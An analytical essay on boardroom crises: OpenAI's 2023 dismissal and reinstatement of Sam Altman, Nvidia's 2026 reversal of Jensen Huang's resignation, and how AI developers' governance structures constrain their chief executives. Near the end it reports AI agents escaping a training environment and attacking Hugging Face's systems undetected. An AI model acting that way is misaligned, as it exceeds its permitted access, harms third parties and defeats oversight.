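Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. In sworn testimony from October 2025, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. Six remained, and the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote for a majority of four.

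The independent directors, most likely through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for screenshots that supported what he had told them. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

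Sutskever "spent about a year gathering evidence" for the board, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His deposition suggests that he put together the written case in less time, since he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them.

The memo's main weakness was its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did a claim about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. Murati had heard that claim from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with him. Sutskever also relied solely on Murati for a damaging claim about Brockman's previous job. When asked, he said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named.

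One section concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought the model should go to the internal panel that reviewed new releases for safety. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. In his deposition, he said he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said that no later facts had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

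If most of the incidents in Sutskever's 52-page memo reached the directors through one person, they are much weaker evidence than dozens of independent warnings would be, because a mistake or a grudge on her part would affect them all. The directors also had their own dealings with Altman, and Toner testified that two members of his management team had raised concerns with the board. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other employees, but he knew of no discussion about doing so.

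The directors could have hired investigators and suspended Altman in the meantime, as Market Basket's board did with its chief executive in 2025. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors may also have had a reason to hurry. In October 2023 Toner published an article that Sutskever recalled as praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If a supporter of Altman had replaced her, the board would have split three to three.

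### From the vote to the return

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and director. OpenAI (2023) said the board had concluded, after "a deliberative review process", that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The directors named Murati interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job at the company, and he quit in protest.

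Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's dismissal. He testified that the directors should have called him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that he could not get clear answers from them afterwards about their reasons. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he said, "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned."

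The directors soon lost the support of the company's senior managers as well. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that these were not such circumstances. McCauley said the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

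Murati held the interim job for two days. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she testified. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

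Late that night Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it soon offered jobs to the rest of the staff. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. He testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

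On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to their board seats, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that OpenAI had not lost any employees or customers.

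The jury also saw texts in which Altman and Nadella, whose company was OpenAI's largest investor, discussed possible new directors after the reinstatement. These directors would oversee Altman, though the texts do not show that either man had the final say in choosing them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced.

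### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023. Over three months, the firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They examined the complaints the old board had received and other issues they came across. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs but kept the findings themselves private.

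WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the board's announcement accurately described the decision and the reasons for it. It also found that the directors believed removing Altman would ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

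The lawyers found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, reinstated Altman as a director and elected three more directors. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy.

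These conclusions are compatible with almost any view of Altman's honesty, so supporters of either side can quote them. A board may dismiss a chief executive for nearly any rational reason, and hardly any conduct obliges it to. The conclusions therefore don't settle the question the directors faced, which was whether Altman had deceived them badly enough that he should go. OpenAI did not say in the summary whether he had deceived them at all. When the lawyers called the announcement accurate, they confirmed that the directors had lost trust in him for the reason they gave, but not that the reason was sound.

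The finding on safety is hard to reconcile with some of the testimony. The memo had a section on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and McCauley said doubts about the board's oversight were growing as the stakes for AI safety rose. Both can be true if the directors worried mainly about Altman's honesty about the company's safety process and not particularly about its products. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, argued that if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said that none was necessary, no board could accept it, even if the model proved safe. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had done this, but the court never decided whether he had.

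The committee was also in an awkward position, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have reopened the crisis. Nobody has shown that this influenced them, and Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. Publishing the full report would have let outsiders judge for themselves. Before the trial, Musk's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the findings, partly on the grounds that OpenAI had disclosed its privileged material selectively. According to Reason (2026), she granted part of the request.

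### Why the dismissal did not hold

The three independent directors gave way even though they still had three of the four remaining votes after Sutskever changed sides. They could have kept Shear, or found somebody else, and let the staff leave.

Weak evidence helps to explain why people who might have defended the directors did not. Nadella, Shear and Murati all wanted a better justification than the board had given. A list of checked incidents might have persuaded Shear, who had no history with the company to protect, but probably not Murati, who knew the evidence better than anyone and put the company's survival first. The memo's flaws cannot explain the staff's revolt, because hardly any employees had seen it. They were reacting to a one-sentence accusation against someone many of them admired.

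The directors also carried out the dismissal badly. They promised a smooth handover under an interim chief executive who, within two days, was trying to bring Altman back, and they expected Brockman to keep working for them after they removed him as chairman. Warning Microsoft and sounding out Murati properly would have exposed both problems, but each extra person who knew about the plan made Altman more likely to find out. Market Basket's directors could prepare openly because they had most of the shareholders' votes behind them, whereas OpenAI's directors had no shareholder support and would lose their majority if one of the four changed sides. Better preparation might have given them more time, but it would not have changed what employees stood to lose.

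Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have made the shares worthless. Staff therefore had a strong reason to want the crisis over, and Altman's return looked like the quickest way to end it. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, said he had not worried about losing it the weekend after the dismissal. Staff might have backed Altman even without a financial incentive. Market Basket's employees walked out in support of their fired chief executive in 2014, although one family owned the company and the employees had no shares to protect.

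Financial interest alone also doesn't explain the threat to leave, because leaving would have destroyed the value of the employees' own shares. Microsoft's offer solved that problem. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring him and others to Microsoft. Spread over 770 people, that would have been nearly $38 million each. Altman told staff that Microsoft had been ready to take all of them "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

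Microsoft's offer also changed the directors' choice. Until then, they could believe that firing Altman kept OpenAI's technology under a board with a duty to humanity. If the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would do the same work for a company with no such duty, and the nonprofit would have very little left. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. This best explains why the directors gave in while they still had the votes. It does not explain how the revolt began, because Brockman had resigned and the executives had demanded Altman's return before Microsoft made its offer public.

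The directors might have resisted longer with allies. At Market Basket, the first dismissal was reversed only when the relatives who had backed it sold their shares, and Uber's investors could threaten to withhold money. OpenAI's structure kept investors from replacing its directors, but it also gave nobody with money in the company a reason to take their side. Sutskever testified that he did not often deal with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's premises about as often as the board met. The two may therefore have had few allies among the staff either.

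On the weekend after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who had both worked at OpenAI, joined a call with the board and sounded excited. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he recalled the other directors being much more supportive. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he could not identify.

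## Nvidia's acceptance and reversal of Jensen Huang's resignation in November 2026

OpenAI's directors gave way when almost the whole staff threatened to leave. Three years later the directors of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, took back their chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he left, although the business was running normally. They were under pressure from a collapsing share price and from the US president. Huang had co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and run it ever since, but he owned only a small minority of the shares, so he could not have voted the directors out.

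### From the first report to the resignation

On October 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Huang and Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She had been a senior executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) reports that, according to the Times, the agencies had determined that she was feeding information to Beijing. China denied trying to ensnare him. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback Hours After He Offers to Return* notes that no public evidence has established that he knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed had also been accused of illegally shipping Nvidia's chips to China, and had said there was "no evidence" of this.

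On Sunday, November 8, Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife, in an email published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*. He apologised to the board, among others, but did not name Alice Huang or mention a relationship with any employee. The board first acted that same day, ten days after the report, when it announced an investigation by a committee of independent directors with outside lawyers. The directors said they had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and that they had confidence in Huang. Neither statement meant much before the investigation had begun, and the directors' confidence in Huang lasted three days.

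On November 10, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell Lipton. A spokesman said Huang would take no part in choosing the lawyers but would continue to lead the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia board hires ex-prosecutor Joon Kim to investigate Jensen Huang*). He therefore kept authority over employees the lawyers might need to interview.

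On November 11 the Times reported a second affair, with one of Huang's direct subordinates at Nvidia. The Associated Press could not confirm it. The directors met late that day to discuss removing him, after the Wall Street Journal reported that they were preparing to fire him. By then the company had lost about $600 billion in market value (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang's fate hangs on Nvidia's board after overnight meeting*). According to a regulatory filing, the board accepted Huang's resignation on November 11. It announced the resignation the next morning. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became chair.

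Whether the board forced Huang out is in dispute. He told the Senate under oath on December 3, "The board did not ask me to leave." Semafor, a news site, reported that at least one director had pressed him to quit before the meeting, according to Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026). One of Semafor's unnamed sources said Huang had been warned to prepare his resignation or face possible dismissal. Both accounts could be literally true, since one director is not the board, but if Semafor's is right, Huang's departure was forced.

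### Six days from refusal to return

On the morning of November 17, Huang wrote on X that he had made "serious mistakes in my personal life" and would be honoured to return if the board wanted him. That evening, Jones told analysts at the start of Nvidia's quarterly earnings call that the board had accepted the resignation unanimously and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". He said Huang had resigned voluntarily after it came out that his private conduct was "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Jones refused to take questions about the matter and said the board would consider internal and external candidates.

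Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter. The quarter had ended on October 25, four days before the first report about Alice Huang, so the revenue is weak evidence of how the company would do without its founder. The forecast came from Kress's management and is better evidence that operations had not suffered.

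A campaign for Huang's return was already under way. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition for it, and an ally of Huang's told the Financial Times about rallying technology leaders to press the board and win over the White House. President Donald Trump had proposed Tim Cook of Apple as the successor on the day Nvidia announced the resignation, but four days later he told reporters he "would not mind" seeing Huang back.

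The following weekend, Trump phoned into an Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang's return. According to *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026), the directors voted unanimously on the evening of Sunday, November 22, to bring him back. They announced the decision the next morning.

In announcing the reversal, Nvidia's directors said a series of meetings with Huang had satisfied them about his "candor and ability to lead", and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made them confident that he posed no national security risk. They said the investigation would continue to its conclusion. The company announced no penalty for Huang and no conditions on his return, and it did not explain why conduct that had broken its code on Tuesday was acceptable the following Monday. Bloomberg reported that the board had not consulted Nvidia's senior leaders,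 who learned of the decision at the last minute.

### What the market was telling the directors

*Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value in the weeks before Huang's return. The losses spread beyond the company, and by Friday, November 20, the Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year. When the board announced Huang's return, Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% in early trading, and at one point more than 34%.

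Fortune described Nvidia that day as a $4 trillion company. If that was its value after the stock rose by a third, it had been worth about $3 trillion before the rise and at least $5.5 trillion before the scandal. Huang's return would then have recovered about $1 trillion, or two fifths of the loss, but left the company worth roughly a quarter less than in October.

That $1 trillion is only a rough guide to what investors thought Huang was worth as a manager, because it probably includes relief that the company was no longer at odds with the president. The $2.5 trillion is a worse guide, because the first $600 billion was lost while Huang was still chief executive, and other things, including reports of an investigation into Nvidia's accounting, were also lowering the share price.

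Even so, $1 trillion is an enormous amount to lose by replacing a chief executive. If the directors considered only the company's value, they could justify refusing to take Huang back only if they expected his future conduct to cost shareholders more than that, which hardly any corporate misconduct has done.

Jones and another director, Brooke Seawell, also held Nvidia shares worth a combined $1.86 billion in June, the Times reported. A 40% fall from that value would have cost them about $740 million. Their holdings gave them the same interest as other shareholders in a quick recovery, and less reason to care about anything the share price did not reflect.

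### The president's call

Trump told CNBC that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly", according to Bomey. When CNBC asked whether Huang would have returned without him, he answered, "I believe my intervention was very important," as quoted in The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

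A president who dislikes a board's decision can hurt the company in more ways than an investor, who can sell shares, sue or vote against the directors. Nvidia needs federal licences to export its best chips, and the FBI and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) were both investigating it. No account of Trump's call describes an explicit threat, but the directors did not need one to see what the government could do.

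The directors asked Trump about the security risk, and he said his administration had given an assurance "at least with everything we know". It's hard to know how reliable this assurance was. The FBI's investigation had been public for only two weeks. The government also had its own interests in Nvidia, since Trump had negotiated a deal for the United States to receive 25% of the revenue from some chip sales to China. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said Trump's intervention "does not bode well" for impartial federal enforcement. Bonta's office is looking into whether Nvidia misled investors and whether its technology reached China.

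Relying on the assurance may also give the directors less legal protection than they would like. The statute protects directors who rely on the company's officers or on experts the company has chosen with reasonable care, and a president campaigning for a particular outcome is neither an officer of the company nor such an expert.

### Weaknesses that were already there

Nvidia had no board chair until Huang resigned. It also had no chief compliance officer, although US export law restricts where it may sell its most valuable products. Huang had as many as 60 direct reports, and the board had not prepared a succession plan, according to the governance specialist Linda Ford, quoted in *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Kahn, 2026). Three of Huang's relatives worked at the company.

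Once the crisis began, the lack of a succession plan did more harm than the other gaps. With no prepared successor to name on the day of the resignation, Nvidia's directors could offer investors only an interim leader and a search, and the shares kept falling while they looked.

The ten directors other than Huang had served for a combined 161 years. The table shows when each one joined and is drawn mainly from *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

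| Director | Joined | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | Venture capitalist and early investor in Nvidia |
| Harvey Jones | 1993 | Former chief executive of Synopsys, which sells chip-design software to Nvidia |
| Mark Stevens | 1993, with a gap from 2006 to 2008 | Venture capitalist and early investor in Nvidia |
| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | Former finance chief of Synopsys |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | Former marketing chief of the National Football League |
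| Stephen Neal | 2019 | Chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | Engineering professor at the California Institute of Technology |
| Aarti Shah | 2020 | Former digital chief of the drug maker Eli Lilly |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | Former president of Taco Bell International |
| Suzanne Nora Johnson | 2026 | Former vice chairman of Goldman Sachs |

Nada Kakabadse, a professor at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that directors should serve at most eight years, because after that they are no longer really independent. Five of the ten directors had passed that limit. Neal, who became the lead independent director, came from a firm that had long worked for the company.

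All of these directors joined under Huang, so by the usual measure the whole board was co-opted. That measure is less informative at a company whose founder never left, because no director could have joined before him. Coxe and Stevens got their seats because their firms had led a $2 million investment in 1993, not as a favour from Huang.

Long service alone also can't explain the reversal. The five directors who had joined since 2019 could have voted against Huang's return, but the board's vote was unanimous. The same ten directors had unanimously accepted his resignation less than two weeks before.

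### Whether the directors met their duty

Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert formerly at the University of Delaware, told Bomey that the episode "shows a total lack of backbone on the part of that board". He mainly questioned how the directors could trust Huang's future statements after he had hidden his affair with Alice Huang from them. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown University, asked what constraints the board could still put on Huang if he could get away with this. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said all the directors should resign.

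Jesse Fried, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard Law School, defended the board. He told Fortune that a board's job is "to generate long-term value for shareholders" and that, judging by the market's reaction, the directors seemed to have served them. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, argued that Huang's continued absence would have harmed the company more than his return.

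The two sides disagree partly about what the board's duty is. If it is only to make shareholders richer, a gain of around $1 trillion in a morning is strong evidence for taking Huang back. But the share price that morning could reflect only what investors knew, and the company's own lawyers had not finished investigating what Huang had done. Investors can also be right that his return raises Nvidia's value and not care whether advanced chips reach the Chinese military, which would mostly harm other people.

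Fried's argument also makes the board's earlier decisions look worse. If Huang was worth that much to shareholders, the directors made an expensive mistake when they accepted his resignation, and another when they ruled out his return six days before changing their minds. Accepting the resignation and reversing it could both be right only if the directors learned something important in between. They say they learned such information from Huang and the government, but they have not said what it was.

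The directors could also have chosen a middle course between refusing Huang and fully restoring him. They could have kept Kress in charge until the investigation ended and publicly promised to reconsider Huang then. Or they could have brought him back to lead engineering, without authority over compliance or the investigation's witnesses. Either option would have recovered less of the share price immediately, but would have left the directors free to act on what their lawyers found.

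On November 17 the board created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, chaired by Nora Johnson, with Neal and Dabiri as members. Nvidia is also looking for its first chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's nominating and governance committee. The compliance officer may prove more useful than the new committee, because employees who suspect the chief executive could tell someone who doesn't report to him. Semafor has reported that the board may also add or replace directors, according to *NVIDIA's Board Is Reportedly Weighing a Shake-Up* (Pritchard, 2026).

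### The Senate hearing

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that his affair with Alice Huang had begun in late 2024 and ended in early 2026 (Bomey and Curi 2026, *Jensen Huang testimony*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. By his own account, then, he was in an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive for several months while the company was a customer, and for several more after Nvidia cut it off. This would be a serious conflict of interest for any chief executive, even if she had no link to Chinese intelligence.

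Huang said he had not believed that the woman was a spy and that the government had never warned him about her. He had held a security clearance, and testified that lawyers had told him he did not have to report the relationship. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he had not known about it. Huang also acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, after earlier saying there was no evidence of this, but he did not believe that Megaspeed had done so.

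Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, alleged afterwards that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress". The Wall Street Journal found that he had misstated the facts about a disputed accounting change, according to Semafor. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, and the committee's leaders agreed to consider it.

Huang testified ten days after the directors said they were satisfied with his candour. *As Huang falters before lawmakers, Nvidia board confronts governance test* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that investors and governance experts called his performance "ugly" and "a disaster", and that some said it would be hard for him to stay. Brooke Lierman, Maryland's comptroller, who helps oversee the state's pension funds, said the testimony gave savers "no comfort".

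### The lawsuit and the unfinished investigation

On December 4, shareholder Rob Jennis sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery over Huang's return. He alleges that the board "found that Jensen had lied to it for a year" and then restored him without explanation before finishing its investigation (The Straits Times, *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs*, 2026). He also accuses Huang of breaching his duties by concealing the relationship (The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

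Like any shareholder suing on a company's behalf, Jennis must first show that asking the board to sue would be pointless. He argues that at least half of the 11 directors, including Huang himself, cannot act independently of Huang, and that each director's vote for Huang's return confirms this. The votes are weak evidence, since an independent director who feared losing another trillion dollars might have voted the same way.

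If Jennis gets past that stage, the business judgment rule will still favour the directors. His best argument is probably the timing, because the directors did not wait for the investigation they had ordered. But the judge in the Market Basket case treated the decision about how much information to gather as a business judgment too. Jennis would also have to show that Huang's return damaged Nvidia, which will be difficult unless fines, settlements or lost licences follow. Investors have filed separate securities fraud suits in San Francisco that could cost the company more.

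On the day Jennis sued, Nvidia announced that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly report to the SEC because of material weaknesses in its internal controls. Such weaknesses could let a significant error in the accounts go undetected, but they don't establish that the accounts are wrong. Kress, who had reportedly clashed with Huang over some of his more aggressive financing plans, must certify the accounts alongside him.

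Nvidia said the same day that the investigation by Kim's firm was still going on. The investigation has not settled whether Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, what she may have learned from Jensen Huang, whether their relationship affected Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, or who at the company knew. The House Intelligence Committee has scheduled a classified hearing with Jensen Huang for December 10. Kim's team will report to directors who have already vouched for his honesty and would have to reverse themselves a third time to act on a finding against him.

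## Whether the boards of AI companies can check their leaders

Nvidia's directors had the legal power to keep Jensen Huang out, but at some companies that build advanced AI, the chief executive can replace any director who opposes him. The table shows who chose the directors at five American AI developers as of December 2026.

| Company | Chief executive | Who chooses and removes the directors | Could he outvote the directors who dismissed him? |
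| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose board fills its own seats | No, he has one of the 11 seats on the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A trust chooses four of seven, and the seven founders together choose three | Not alone, and the founders cannot choose a majority |
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, who together have just over half the votes | No |
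| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who has about three fifths of the votes | Yes |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk, who has a majority of the votes | Yes, and they cannot dismiss him without his votes |

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all have dual-class shares. Meta's board can dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then elect new directors and take his job back. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk, because only holders of a class of shares he controls can remove him as chief executive, according to the company's 2026 filing for its share sale. At Alphabet, Pichai's job depends on the support of Page and Brin. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead tried giving power over directors to people who are supposed to put the company's purpose ahead of its profits.

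### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI spent almost two years reorganising after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the original nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and owns 26% of the company. The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can remove them, although a 26% stake would not normally let it choose the board.

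The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities and could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's reorganisation, insisted that its nonprofit keep control. OpenAI agreed to this in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced the day after that agreement that she would not object, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She had obtained a commitment that the company would put public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests (JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*).

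The agreement with California also gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to require changes to safety procedures and to halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The Foundation's directors must report to the attorneys general twice a year, and the company's senior staff must do so four times a year. Any plan to restrict the Foundation's rights requires 21 days' notice, and the attorneys general kept the right to sue, according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

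The weak point of OpenAI's two-board structure is that almost the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the reorganisation. Bret Taylor chairs both. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards as it considered going public as early as 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

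Delaware had asked only that, within a year, two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, not serve on the company's board (WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, already met this condition. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, would join the Foundation's board and the safety committee. Christiano attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

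The Foundation is supposed to be able to overrule the company's directors if they protect a chief executive who has misled them. At a full meeting of the Foundation's 11 directors, an ordinary majority is six, so Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of at least four people who also sit on the company's board. Without those votes, the two couldn't remove anyone, but they could ask awkward questions and complain to the attorneys general.

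The safety committee's power to halt a release is more useful because it does not require dismissing anyone. Directors who doubt what the chief executive has told them about a model can delay its release while they investigate, and staff have much less reason to revolt.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" that splits power over the board between two groups.

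Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and the trustees choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees serving when Anthropic filed: Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

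Another single share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, and issuing more shares cannot dilute it. The share would keep its votes even after the founders gave away 80% of their stakes in Anthropic, as each has pledged to do. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, it follows the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

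The trust faces a further check on one of its four seats, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. Stock exchange rules ordinarily allow only independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt and has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* She is the chief executive's sister. So founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

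Nobody has reported that the trust wants to remove Dario Amodei, but a vacant board seat could have blocked an attempt. When Anthropic filed, the board had six members, because one of the trust's seats had been empty since May. The three directors chosen by the trust were Reed Hastings of Netflix, Christopher Liddell, formerly of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis. If they had proposed dismissing Amodei and the other three directors had opposed it, the vote would have tied and the motion would have failed.

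The three also could not have met alone, because a seven-seat board normally needs four directors for a quorum, and an empty seat still counts towards the seven. The trust would first have had to fill the seat. If it was the seat with the extra check, the nominating committee could have sent the choice to a vote of the staff. Filling a seat in order to remove a chief executive would warn him, which OpenAI's directors took care to avoid in 2023.

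The trust had the power to fill the vacancy, so it was partly responsible for the weakness. If all four of its seats were filled and those directors agreed, they could dismiss the chief executive at a single meeting. The founders elect three directors, so they could keep him on the board, but they could not reinstate him as chief executive.

### What directors can find out

When a chief executive tells the board that a new model is safe, directors may have nothing to check that is as simple as a bank balance. The staff who test the model work for the chief executive, and directors would need to know which tests they ran, how hard they tried to make the model misbehave, and whether they reported the results in full.

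Under OpenAI's safety rules, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's safety committee can step in, but only if it learns of a problem in time. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's reorganisation, doubted that a few part-time directors could do this work, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

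Management may not know about a problem either. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating. Nobody noticed the escape when it happened, so even an honest chief executive could not have warned the board. Dishonesty is only one reason a board may hear nothing, and replacing the chief executive would not fix the others.

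Expertise on the board should help, and Christiano can judge a description of a safety test better than a banker can. But in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he asked the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". He was right not to ask people to rely on his presence, because even an expert director who sees only what management chooses to show can be wrong.

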